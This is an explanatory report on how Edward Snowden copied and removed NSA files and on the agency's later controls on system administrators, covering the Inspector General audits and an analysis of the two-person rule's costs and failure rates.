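# NSA controls on system administrators after the Snowden disclosures

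## How did Edward Snowden's access let him copy the NSA's files?

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In June 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing secret documents about its surveillance programs. Their source was Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor who had spent a year as a system administrator at the agency's center in Hawaii. The disclosures started a long public argument about surveillance, and also led government officials to ask how one technician had managed to leave with the files.

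The NSA responded by announcing controls on people who had Snowden's kind of access, including a two-person rule for sensitive work, a large cut in the number of administrators, and closer monitoring of those who stayed. How well those controls fit the breach depends on what Snowden did. By the agency's own account, he could read most of the files without an administrator's powers, but he needed those powers to get the files out.

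### What an administrator can do

A system administrator maintains, configures and operates computer systems. The work includes installing software, creating accounts, repairing servers and moving data about, and an ordinary user's rights would not allow it. So the job brings privileged access: by the NSA's definition, which the Department of Defense Inspector General used in an audit of 2016, a higher level of access than normal use of a system needs. (An inspector general is an internal but independent auditor of a government body.)

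File permissions are a weak defense against a system administrator. On a typical system, each file has a list of the accounts that may read or alter it, and the operating system checks the list when someone tries to open the file. This stops ordinary users, but an administrator can add an account to the list, or reset the password of a colleague who is already on it and log in as that colleague. Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's inquiry into the leak, said that administrators hold passwords that let them go around the security measures, "and that's what Snowden did". His remark appears in *The NSA and Snowden*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on how the agency could have prevented the breach.

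A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Top secret, the highest of the basic levels, covers information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Some secrets also fall under sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a set of restricted categories that require further approval. Snowden held the combined clearance, written as TS/SCI.

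In principle, people with a security clearance may see a particular document only if their work requires it, a rule known as need-to-know. The intelligence agencies had deliberately loosened that rule after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when critics faulted them for failing to share information with each other. The NSA's 2009 Presidential Transition Book, a briefing binder for Barack Obama, described the change as a move from "need to know" to "need to share".

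A person can easily carry data off a closed network on removable media, which is storage that can be taken out of a running computer, such as a USB drive or a disc. The NSA uses the term "data transfer agent" for someone whom an authorizing officer has approved to move data to or from a system this way.

### From Dell to Hong Kong

The fullest official account of the breach is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee adopted it unanimously (*Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report*, 2016) and released a heavily redacted version that December.

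Snowden had first worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), in what the committee called an entry-level computer support job. He came to the NSA in 2009 through Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell bought the same year. He began as a system administrator at an American air base in Japan. A routine background reinvestigation ended in May 2011 and found nothing against him. Government reviewers later called it incomplete, partly because the investigators had never spoken to his CIA supervisors.

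At the end of March 2012, after a leave of absence, Snowden moved to Hawaii for Dell. He worked in an underground complex known as the Kunia tunnel, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. That June, a software patch he had installed crashed servers at several NSA sites. He quarreled with a manager about it by email, copied in a senior executive and received a reprimand. In its published highlights from the review, the House Intelligence Committee dated the start of his mass downloading to July 12, 2012, a few weeks after the quarrel. The Inspector General placed the copying between August 2012 and May 2013.

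Snowden contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013. In late March 2013 he left Dell for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. Officials kept calling him a systems administrator, but his last post was infrastructure analyst, as he told *The Guardian* and as the South China Morning Post's *Edward Snowden's bland job title hid his real power* recounts. The new job gave him access to more documents but not a computer from which he could remove them, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours, though he no longer had any work to do there.

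On May 15 Snowden asked his supervisor for two weeks of unpaid medical leave. Four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3 and reported him to the NSA on June 5, the day *The Guardian* ran its first article. He flew on to Moscow on June 23, and Russia granted him asylum on August 1. He still lives there. In October 2026 his wife and children were in the process of obtaining Russian citizenship, according to his lawyer in Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

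### How the copying worked

Most of the documents Snowden took were available to anyone with his clearance. In NPR's *Officials* (2013), two officials said the documents had been in a file-sharing area of the NSA's intranet, where analysts could read and discuss them. They said anyone with a TS/SCI clearance, which thousands of people held, could get in. *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*, a *Foreign Policy* article by Shane Harris republished by SBS, reports an interview in which Lonny Anderson, then the agency's technology director, said the same of "the lion's share" of the documents. Eight days after Snowden named himself as the source, White House officials asked Anderson whether there was another Snowden, and he said he didn't know.

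Snowden copied files in bulk with scrapers, programs that fetch files automatically from a list of web addresses. The House committee named two, wget and DownThemAll. Both were on the NSA's networks for administrators to use, because they can complete large transfers over slow or unstable connections. Where the agency had numbered its pages in order, Snowden wrote a short script to generate the addresses and collected every page. The committee noted that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

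Snowden's memoir describes a system called Heartbeat, which the unredacted parts of the House account do not mention. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), which is hostile but detailed, he wrote that his supervisor had approved the system, which scanned several agencies' networks for new documents and copied them in full to Hawaii in case the cable to headquarters failed. He also wrote that nearly everything he later gave to journalists came through it. If that is right, the bulk collection was authorized and he hid only its purpose. In both accounts, someone noticed how much he had stored. The committee found that a fellow administrator asked why Snowden's network drive was so full, and that he gave an answer that fitted his duties. The memoir mentions a complaint that he had exceeded his storage quota.

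Administrator rights mattered more in what Snowden did next, which an ordinary user could not have done. According to the committee, he used them to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him, including personnel files of people who had been deciding on a job he had applied for. Anderson confirmed that Snowden had used his privileges to reach some data he would not normally have seen, but called it a small portion of the total.

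Snowden then had to get the files out of the building. In 2012 the Hawaii center was replacing desktop computers with "thin clients", terminals that show a desktop running on a distant server and store nothing. As a stopgap it also used "thin-on-thick" machines, full desktop computers that acted only as terminals. Snowden asked for one in late August 2012. He needed no special approval because such machines were common there. The committee wrote that this arrangement opened a loophole. Snowden knew that the NSA logged every action on a full desktop computer while it was connected to the network. The redactions begin at that point. The most likely reading is that he worked on the machine's own disk, where the logging did not reach. That would match his memoir, in which he moves files to an old Dell computer on the pretext of compatibility testing and sorts them there.

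Snowden wrote that he then copied the files to mini and micro SD cards, the kind used in cameras and phones. A single card could take eight hours to fill. He carried them past the guards in his sock, in his cheek or at the bottom of a pocket. *The NSA and Snowden*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argued that a one-minute check with a handheld metal detector would have found any such device. Snowden's answer, in effect, is that the cards contain so little metal that they hardly trigger a detector. No public test has settled whether a detector would have found them.

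Anderson said this last stage depended on Snowden's job, because an administrator could remove data from the network and "a normal user would not have been able to". The agency's systems would not alert anyone when an administrator did so. The earlier stage had raised no alarm either, because Dell paid Snowden to move large amounts of data between servers. Some of that work involved taking sensitive documents to a safer place, where the NSA could tag them and track who read them. Snowden "wasn't a ghost", one official told NPR, and colleagues saw him moving documents as part of his job.

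### What remains in dispute

The government's figure for the theft is about 1.5 million documents, taken from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a top secret network that the intelligence agencies share. The House Intelligence Committee's count excludes another 374,000 documents that were blank. The figure reflects what Snowden could have taken or touched more than what anyone has shown he kept. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received the files, made this point in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything within reach. He also quoted Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, who said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded".

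Far fewer documents have been published. The committee said that less than 0.1 per cent of the total had been published as of August 2016, which means fewer than 1,500 documents. *New details from the Snowden files found by the Libroot collective* (2026) puts the count at about 1,200. The number Snowden gave to journalists is between the published count and the total. An article in *Communications of the ACM* estimated it at up to 200,000 and said the NSA did not dispute that figure.

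It is harder to establish whether Snowden used colleagues' credentials. Reuters reported in November 2013 that he might have persuaded as many as 25 co-workers to give him their logins and passwords. Two months later, in a live online chat, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking "an army of co-workers". The House committee, citing a briefing the NSA gave in July 2013, wrote that he asked "several" colleagues for their credentials and that one of them lost his clearance and resigned. The resignation is the best evidence on the point because resignations are documented. It suggests that at least one colleague shared a credential, but it doesn't show what Snowden told him or support the figure of 25. Snowden's memoir doesn't mention the accusation, according to a review of the book.

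*Why it was easy for Edward Snowden to impersonate top NSA officials*, an article in The Week, repeats another account, which unnamed intelligence sources gave NBC News. They said Snowden had used his position as an administrator to assume the electronic identities of senior officials and reach 20,000 documents. This would have required privileged access but no help from colleagues. Asking a colleague for a password requires no special access, only a plausible reason, which an administrator usually has. The two claims therefore suggest different remedies, and the public record confirms neither in detail.

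Critics also object to how the committee worked. To avoid disturbing a future trial, its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. Emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016) went through the review page by page and found that much of the material on his character was hearsay of this kind. It also gives Snowden's innocent explanation for the July 2012 downloads, that he was transferring files from Maryland to Hawaii. Gellman attacked the committee's claims that Snowden had lied about his schooling and his army discharge, citing a high school equivalency diploma and army papers he had examined. The committee acknowledged the diploma claim in a footnote to the full text but kept its conclusion. Snowden tweeted that the document was "rifled with obvious falsehoods" (The Intercept, *Newly Declassified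 House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods*, 2016) and also called it "accidentally exonerating" (Common Dreams, *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating Says Snowden*, 2016).

These objections weaken the committee's portrait of Snowden more than its account of his methods. The technical pages rely mainly on the NSA's forensic reconstruction, and Snowden's own statements largely agree with that reconstruction on the essentials (the scraping, the spare computer, and the cover his duties gave him).

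Whether Snowden was a whistleblower is a separate question. Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union began a campaign for a presidential pardon in September 2016 (The Week, *House committee counters Edward Snowden pardon push, biopic with brutal report*). That same week, members of the House Intelligence Committee wrote to the president: "He is not a whistleblower. He is a criminal" (discussed in Federation of American Scientists, *Snowden Aftermath*, 2016). The committee's legal argument was that he had gone to the press without using any official channel for complaints. The NSA (2016) stated that it had searched his email and found no message raising concerns about its programs. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* disputes this, drawing on emails the agency released. When the committee released its review, Adam Schiff, its senior Democrat, said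 that most of the material had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Gellman thought the disclosures had done some harm but much more good.

### The rules already in force

The House committee believed that fairly simple steps would have prevented the theft or sharply reduced it: detecting scraper misuse automatically, disabling removable-media ports on workstations, and requiring a second person to be present for every transfer to removable media. The first two ideas were not new in 2013, and the military had already acted on one of them.

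In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of records from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. That December the military ordered its personnel to stop using removable media on SIPRNet, its network for information up to the secret level. The order did not cover the top secret networks that Snowden's files came from. In 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider threat program. NPR journalists who interviewed Anderson reported that some NSA computers still had USB ports that accepted thumb drives when Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013.

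The NSA had data transfer agents but no reliable list of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency had kept the list by hand, that the list had become corrupted in the months before the breach, and that nobody knew how many agents there were. The NSA also did not know how many people held privileged access.

In the 1980s the NSA had written a stricter standard for computers that hold secrets at several levels, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. On a machine built to its higher grades, every document has a label and every user a clearance. The system compares the two, so a user with a secret clearance cannot open a top secret file even if the file's owner allows it. Compartments can divide documents further, so that people see only those for their own work. The Orange Book also provided for a second person's approval to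 guard against a rogue administrator. *The NSA and Snowden*, whose author had once extended an Orange Book system, asks why the agency abandoned its own standard and put such documents on SharePoint.

Newer international criteria formally replaced the Orange Book during the 2000s, so "abandoned" is a little harsh. The Orange Book's labels alone would have done little to protect the shared intranet, because Snowden's clearance already satisfied the labels on most of the documents there. Only narrow compartments would have kept him out, and the NSA had spent the decade after 2001 opening them up so that its analysts could read one another's work.

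## What did the NSA promise after June 2013, and who checked?

The NSA began fixing its security in June 2013, the month the first stories appeared. It named the campaign Secure the Net, which by 2015 had 40 initiatives in three groups: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data, and more oversight of personnel. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015.

The public heard about the list in December 2013, when Richard Ledgett gave the interview reported in Reuters' *After cataclysmic Snowden affair, NSA faces winds of change* (2013). The version that the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran gives the number of measures as 41. The list changed over time, which probably explains the extra one. The measures included tagging data so that the agency could track it, requiring two-person control wherever someone could access data, and checking administrators' access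 more often. Ledgett did not claim that they would stop every leak, saying that whenever you trust people, "there is always a chance that someone will betray you".

Most of the initiatives are still secret. The Department of Defense Inspector General's 2016 audit lists all 40, but censors left only seven names legible. The House Intelligence Committee named two more in its review of the breach: two-person control over transfers to removable media, and a move toward continuous evaluation, meaning automated checks on people with security clearances between full background investigations.

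In June 2015 the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 initiatives, by its own count. The Inspector General listed only one earlier audit relevant to the campaign, a classified report on server security by the NSA's own inspector general, issued that same month. NSA officials said the director had approved an extension of the missed deadline for eight initiatives, but the documents they supplied did not support this.

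### How the auditors worked

Congress ordered an outside check in a classified annex to the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2016. It told the Inspector General to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited and completed every initiative. The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and issued their report on August 29.

The reviewers did less than Congress had asked for. They examined seven of the 40 initiatives. All seven concerned privileged access, which the reviewers judged to carry the most risk.

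| Initiative | When the NSA reported it complete | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new system administration model, with tiers of access | December 2014 | Implemented |
| Count the system administrators and remove privileged access from users who did not need it | August 2013 | Implemented |
| Put two-person access control on data centers and machine rooms | Still under way in 2016 | Partly implemented |
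| Require two-stage authentication, an added login step, for system administration | Still under way in 2016 | Partly implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | March 2014 | Not effectively implemented |
| Monitor what privileged users do | No date published | Not effectively implemented |

The auditors visited the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, its center in Texas, its data center in Utah, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They read policies and logs, interviewed managers and privileged users, tried to get into server racks, and tested whether the new login step kept people out of systems they weren't approved to use.

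The auditors chose the sites and interviewees by judgment, not at random, so nobody can project the results onto the whole agency with a known margin of error. This limits the favorable findings more than the unfavorable ones. A few unlocked server racks are enough to show that the NSA had not locked all of them, but a well-run room at one site is no evidence about a room at another. The findings on the numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents hardly depend on the sample, because the auditors based them on records (or missing records) for the entire agency.

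The choice of what to examine left two larger gaps. The four sites did not include the Hawaii center, where Snowden had worked, and the seven initiatives left out two-person control over transfers to removable media, although the House committee counted that among the steps that would have stopped him.

### Action before planning

The auditors attributed all three failures to the NSA having started work without a strategy, a plan for carrying it out, or a way to tell when an initiative was complete. Working groups had chosen activities that seemed sufficient, and no one had recorded their reasoning. Internal reports contained little detail about what staff had done, and officials admitted writing some of them after declaring the initiative complete. The auditors concluded that the agency had reported initiatives as finished when it had made only partial progress or had not achieved their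 purpose.

The table shows that the NSA recorded its cut in privileged users as complete in July 2013, a month before it recorded its count of administrators as finished. When the auditors asked repeatedly for the number of privileged users before and after the cut, officials could not document either number. The same thing happened with data transfer agents. Both initiatives were presumably among the 34 that the NSA reported to Congress as complete, so the number actually completed was probably lower.

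According to the auditors, the NSA's deputy chief information officer consistently told them that the agency was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after the work began.

Gregory Smithberger, the chief information officer, asked the auditors to reword the deputy's remark and suggested the terms "tactical", "sense of urgency" and "reactionary". He wrote that the agency had reacted instead of planning because it urgently needed to limit the danger from insiders. The auditors agreed that the approach had been reactionary but did not change their sentence. Smithberger also objected to any suggestion that the NSA could eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed that it could not, but replied that it could have reduced the risk further.

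The NSA was more positive in its covering letter, calling the progress "a good news story". It said it had rebuilt its defenses while running a vast network whose demands changed daily. It also mentioned the policy of "need to share", which had changed how its computer systems had to work, and said it relied on layers of defense because no single measure would be enough.

The NSA could fairly cite urgency for acting without a plan in the summer of 2013. It did not know what else Snowden had taken or whether anyone was copying him, and waiting for a strategy document would have been hard to defend. But urgency does little to excuse the lack of a plan in 2015, when the agency was reporting completed work to Congress, or the lack of basic figures in 2016.

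### The House committee's verdict

The House Intelligence Committee finished its own review in September 2016, a few weeks after the audit. It concluded that the NSA and the other intelligence agencies had "not done enough" to reduce the chance of another Snowden. In July 2014, a year after the first disclosures, many of the initiatives were unfinished, including some that the committee considered relatively simple, such as the added login step for administrators. The NSA listed six as unfinished in June 2015 and four in August 2016, so by its own lists it had completed only two in fourteen months.

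Congress had already directed the NSA to produce a plan for completing the security improvements by the end of 2018, three and a half years after the original deadline. The plan had to cover systems the agency used outside its buildings, as well as its enclaves, which are small networks that stand alone or sit behind a barrier such as a firewall.

The committee took the numbers of unfinished initiatives from the NSA's status lists and relied on the Inspector General for the quality of the finished ones, so its verdict does not independently confirm the audit. It added a judgment about pace, which seems right because three years is a long time to leave an administrator's login only partly protected after a breach of this size.

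The committee's summary of the audit became public in December 2016, six months before the audit itself. The Pentagon released a redacted copy of the audit only after *The New York Times* sued for it, as Kahn reported in *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms* (2017).

Censors had removed the counts of users, much of what the auditors saw in the machine rooms, and most of the wording of the three recommendations. The substance of two recommendations survives elsewhere in the text, although FCW's *Watchdog*, an article in a trade publication on government technology, described all three as fully redacted. The auditors wanted a strategy with milestones and metrics for extending the login and monitoring controls to every administrator. They also wanted consistent rules for granting privileged access and data transfer rights, with a periodic check on how many people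 the agency's work required.

The published copy therefore shows which initiatives had fallen short and why, but not how much danger remained. For example, the auditors wrote that the NSA "did not consistently secure server racks". They saw unlocked racks at three of the four sites, but the published copy does not show how many were unlocked or what they held. The auditors also found that the NSA had not extended the added login step to all high-risk users, which could mean that a handful lacked it or that most did.

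### The audit of 2017

The follow-up, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise*, came out on December 19, 2017, and had a wider subject. According to the office's public summary, the auditors examined whether the NSA had effective controls to protect its devices, systems, enclaves and networks from outsiders as well as insiders. This time they sampled devices in Hawaii. The report is much harder to read than the earlier one because its findings are almost entirely blacked out. The public has to work from a few headings, the legible parts of the recommendations, and the NSA's reply.

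The auditors told the NSA to identify every device connected to its network and to establish how many enclaves it had and where they were, which suggests that it lacked reliable lists of either. The NSA acknowledged in its reply that it was still finding new enclaves. Two other recommendations repeated the complaint of 2016. The auditors asked the director to verify that the initiatives the agency had reported as complete met their goals, and they asked the chief information officer for a comprehensive plan with metrics.

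Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, did not call this a good news story. In a letter of November 22, 2017, he accepted four failings:

- the lack of a prioritized, comprehensive strategy
- an inability to carry out the agency's plans in full
- insufficient internal controls
- a failure to set up an adequate regime of physical inspections

Rogers expected to complete the improvements in the third quarter of fiscal 2018, which ran from April to June 2018. He invited the auditors to come back later that fiscal year and see whether the agency had succeeded.

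The NSA also gave a new explanation for the delays. Until August 2016, its chief information officer set security policy for all of the agency's computing but managed only part of it, while other directorates ran many of their own systems. A reorganization that month put all the systems under one directorate. The earlier division of control explains the delays better than urgency does, because an official who does not control a network can't easily certify that it is secure. By late 2017, the agency had also added a kind of test that Secure the Net lacked in 2013, a checklist of technical measures for every network and enclave, with someone designated to verify each item.

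The NSA's account conflicts with the earlier audit on when the risk assessment for Secure the Net took place. NSA officials wrote in 2017 that Secure the Net had begun with a formal risk assessment by a team of experts. The auditors had dated the assessment they knew of to April 2016, long after the work began. The two documents may refer to different assessments, but the redactions make it impossible to check.

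The NSA disputed only part of the criticism of its physical inspections. The auditors had found that it carried out fewer random entrance inspections after making them one of its security initiatives. The NSA answered that the auditors had overlooked checks by contract guards in its lobbies, and that exit inspections had increased overall. The published copy omits the totals. The NSA described these additional checks as random exit inspections without metal detectors, so they would probably not have caught someone with a memory card in his sock.

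The NSA's promises also failed to satisfy the auditors. The agency agreed with their findings, but the auditors classed eight of their ten recommendations as unresolved. They used "unresolved" to mean that the NSA had either not agreed to a recommendation or not proposed steps that would address it. They asked for further comments by January 19, 2018.

Neither audit covers the period after the new deadline. In July 2019, about a year after the agency had expected to finish, Defense One (2019) reported some later findings by the NSA's own inspector general. Some programs were working well, and managers had closed 438 older recommendations in six months. But security plans for the agency's systems were "often inaccurate and/or incomplete", and staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. Some data centers and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person access control, which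 the Pentagon's auditors had marked as only partly in place three years earlier.

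## How does the two-person rule work, and was it put into practice?

The two-person rule began with nuclear weapons. The US military adopted it during the Cold War so that nobody would be alone with a warhead or its critical parts. The Department of Defense's definition requires at least two authorized people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task at hand, so even a trustworthy guard can't serve as the second person if he doesn't understand the work.

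The best-known example of the two-person rule is the launch of a Minuteman missile. Two officers check the order and then turn their keys at the same moment, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. Both officers know the short, scripted procedure, so either would notice a wrong step.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) recalled in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the Navy later began requiring two people to handle encryption keys, after John Walker, a chief warrant officer, sold such keys to the Soviet Union. One reader, Clive Robinson, replied under the post that this precedent was a poor guide for computers, because a key was then a physical object that moved through a guarded building under a written procedure, where a colleague could watch it. Administrators often repair things for which no procedure exists, and they work on data that anyone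 with access can copy easily and out of sight.

### What Alexander announced

General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told the House Intelligence Committee on June 18, 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators. Five days later, he said on ABC News that the NSA was putting in place "a two-man rule" and ways to track what administrators were doing and taking (both statements are reported in Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?*).

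In July Alexander said the NSA had implemented the rule, according to a news report that Schneier quoted. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency now locked the server rooms that held this information and admitted people only in pairs. The Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies would do the same after a pilot at the NSA.

Alexander added that the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix, which would take time. The quoted passage does not define "site", but he probably meant rooms, systems or points on the network. *The NSA and Snowden* puts the NSA's workforce at about 40,000 employees and perhaps as many contractors, so 15,000 buildings would mean one for every five people. With that many sites still to change, "implemented" can only have meant that the work had started.

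His description also did not distinguish between controls that work differently. Locking a server room limits physical access to the machines, while having a colleague at the administrator's desk guards against misuse of commands, which can be typed from another building.

### Two people in the machine room

The NSA's two-person access control covers data centers and machine rooms, where the agency keeps servers and storage. In a strict version, the door opens only after two people on an access list have each presented their own credentials. They stay together until they leave, and a log records who came and when. The racks inside have their own locks. *The NSA and Snowden* recommends two locks on every cage, with a different person holding the key to each.

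The second person can stop a colleague from pulling out a disk or plugging in a device. Someone who can touch a server can get around most of its software protections, for instance by starting it from his own drive. But the second person will miss what the colleague types unless the second person reads the screen and understands it. He will also miss everything that other administrators do to the same machine over the network, which is how they do most of their work.

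*The NSA and Snowden* found no indication that Snowden had exploited weak physical security. Auditors have published findings on only one form of the two-person rule, and it guards physical access, a route he isn't known to have used. It is still worth having, because a thief who can't use the network may try the hardware.

### Two people for every copy

The House Intelligence Committee wanted a second person present whenever someone copied data to removable media, and the NSA made this one of its Secure the Net initiatives. In a simple version, an administrator lists the files, the destination and the reason. A data transfer agent checks the list against the job, watches the copying and signs the log. The agent can refuse a copy that is far too large or unrelated to any task, but is less likely to catch a few extra documents in a large, legitimate batch, because nobody reads thousands of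 files before approving a transfer.

An administrator can ignore the two-person rule and copy files alone if the computer has a working card slot. By his own account, Snowden filled memory cards on an old Dell computer that he had obtained on a pretext. The rule therefore depends on the committee's other recommendation, to disable the ports on workstations.

*The NSA and Snowden* describes a version of the two-person rule enforced by encryption. Each person has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can lock data with the public key, but only the matching secret key can unlock it. In the article's hypothetical example, Snowden moves files with the help of a colleague called Julia.

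1. Snowden selects the files on the first computer, where only one program can write to a USB drive.
2. The program asks whose public key to use and rejects his own, so he enters Julia's.
3. The program encrypts the files and writes them to the drive, which Snowden carries to the second computer.
4. A matching program there moves the encrypted files into Julia's account.
5. Julia logs in, gives her passphrase and a fingerprint or badge, decrypts the files and puts them where they belong.

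Snowden could still have walked out with the drive, but he couldn't have read it. The scheme would fail if he had administrator rights on either computer, because he could then copy the files before the program encrypted them. The article therefore proposes barring people who transfer data from administering the machines at either end.

The article estimates that a competent programmer could write the two programs in a day or two. That is believable, but dividing the staff would have taken much longer at an agency that did not know who its data transfer agents were and went on to approve more of them. Under this design, Julia also has no say in whether the transfer should happen, since she sees the files only after they have moved. The design can't stop someone from photographing a screen either, as the article acknowledges.

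### Approval before a command takes effect

Command approval works like a business check that needs two signatures. One administrator enters a request, such as creating an account or changing someone's rights, and the system queues it. A second person, who cannot enter requests, reads it and either rejects it or approves it for the system to carry out.

*The NSA and Snowden* presents the two-person rule as an Orange Book concept. The Orange Book itself was less specific. At its higher grades, it required systems to separate operator functions from administrator functions. Later systems apply the two-person rule to opening files, and some AI developers use it to control access to their model weights.

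The approver sees the exact command and can stop it before it does harm, which monitoring after the fact can't do. He can also work from another building. But he has to understand what he reads. A long script can hide one bad line, and a harmless-looking change can leave an opening for later. One reader of Schneier's post argued that the partner would need to know every security setting equally well, and that a single command entered while he looked away could be enough. If the approval opens a whole session instead of releasing one command, the approver doesn't see the commands that follow.

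A computer can also verify only that two accounts have approved something, not that two people have. The House committee found that at least one colleague had shared his credentials with Snowden. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2022 to March 2023 describes another case, in which a senior executive gave an assistant the passwords to a profile on a classified system. The assistant used the profile to do administrative work on the executive's behalf. An assistant who had an approver's password could both make a request and approve it.

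Two-stage authentication verifies one person's identity, so it is not a two-person rule, but its extra login step can make a borrowed password useless on its own.

### How often does the second person have to be right?

Suppose the NSA has 1,000 administrators and one of them is dishonest. He could act alone without the two-person rule, but the rule requires a partner, and the other 999 administrators are all honest.

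Even an honest second person can approve an improper request by mistake. Suppose this happens with 5 per cent of improper requests, and a dishonest administrator makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is an illustration, since the NSA has published no such error rate. The true rate could be much higher for an administrator with a good cover story. Snowden had one because his job was to move large amounts of data, so a partner watching him do it would have seen routine work.

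The calculation also assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the dishonest administrator. If approvers report one refusal in ten to security staff, and a report ends his access, his chance of getting a request approved within 20 attempts falls from 64 to about 33 per cent. If they report half of their refusals, it falls below 10 per cent. Halving the error rate to 2.5 per cent without any reporting would still leave him a 40 per cent chance. An agency with limited resources should therefore make sure that someone follows up refusals before it works on reducing approvers' errors.

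Nor are the attempts likely to be independent, because some people are careless every time. Suppose the 5 per cent average comes from 50 administrators who approve everything, while the rest never approve an improper request. The result then depends on who picks the partner:

| How the dishonest administrator gets a partner | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| The agency assigns one at random and never changes it | 5 per cent |
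| The agency draws a new one for each attempt | 64 per cent |
| He chooses, and knows who is careless | Near certainty |

An agency should not let administrators choose their own approvers, but it is harder to decide whether partners should be fixed or rotated. One reader of Schneier's post proposed rotating staff every few months, because people who work closely for hours start to trust and defer to each other. Rotation weakens that trust but makes it more likely that a dishonest administrator will be paired with someone careless. With a new partner every three months, the chance of this happening within two years would be about one in three. Managers could reduce that risk by planting improper requests to see who approves them.

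Random assignment works better against collusion. If two of the 1,000 administrators are dishonest, a random draw has a 1 in 999 chance of pairing them, but if they can choose each other, the rule offers no protection. Trusted people do sometimes conspire. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in 1984. Several of Schneier's readers thought that a leaker with a moral cause might win over a partner in time. But the leaker would first have to raise the subject with someone who might report him.

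### What a second person costs

Schneier called two-person control "an effective, if expensive, security measure" and said the NSA could use it while it worked out what else to do. Dave Frymier, chief information security officer at Unisys, told Route Fifty much the same and wondered why the agency hadn't been doing it all along.

Two very different estimates of the expense could both be right, because one is a share of the whole payroll and the other covers only the cost of running the systems. *The NSA and Snowden* estimated that another 1,000 administrators to watch the existing ones would add "a trivial 1%" to the payroll. One of Schneier's readers expected the cost of running the systems to triple or quadruple, because pairs would also work more slowly. If the agency needed 4,000 administrators instead of 1,000, its workforce of about 80,000 would grow by less than 4 per cent.

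A shortage of qualified staff was probably a bigger limit than money. The extra administrators would have needed skills and clearances that take years to acquire, and the NSA was about to announce a 90 per cent cut in its administrators. The rule also slows urgent work, since nobody can fix a server that fails at night until a second person is available. Another reader predicted that managers would expect two people to finish in half the time and press them to split up, or that one would work while the other played with his phone.

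Requiring a second person's approval takes fewer staff than requiring their presence, because one reviewer can serve several colleagues. An agency can also require approval only for the most dangerous acts, such as copying in bulk, changing access rights or turning off logs. To reduce the work further, Route Fifty suggested granting privileges for a single task and withdrawing them when it is done, which leaves fewer powerful accounts to watch.

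### Can more guards mean less security?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure, partly because any new guard might be a thief. If each administrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dishonest, a group of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one dishonest member, and a group of 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance. Hiring 1,000 watchers would therefore increase the danger if they had full administrator rights and could use them alone.

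The Orange Book tradition deals well with the risk of a dishonest approver by separating the power to approve requests from the power to start them. An approver can then steal data only with the help of a dishonest requester, and random assignment makes that pairing rare. This protection fails if the agency enforces the separation badly, for instance by also giving approvers ordinary administrator accounts.

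Sagan also argued that people relax when they believe someone else is watching, like the partner with the phone. An agency can respond by making one named person answerable for each approval and by testing approvers with planted requests. *The NSA and Snowden* makes the opposite point, that people are less likely to be dishonest when someone is watching them, which is why armored car crews work in pairs. Both effects can be real, because a bored partner may still deter a thief who can't tell how closely the partner is watching.

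Sagan's remaining reason is that managers who feel safer take bigger risks. An agency might give more people access to a system, or put off closing its USB ports, because it believes two people are always present. Dividing powers does not prevent this, and a rule that exists mainly on paper could encourage the same confidence as one that works.

### What inspectors found

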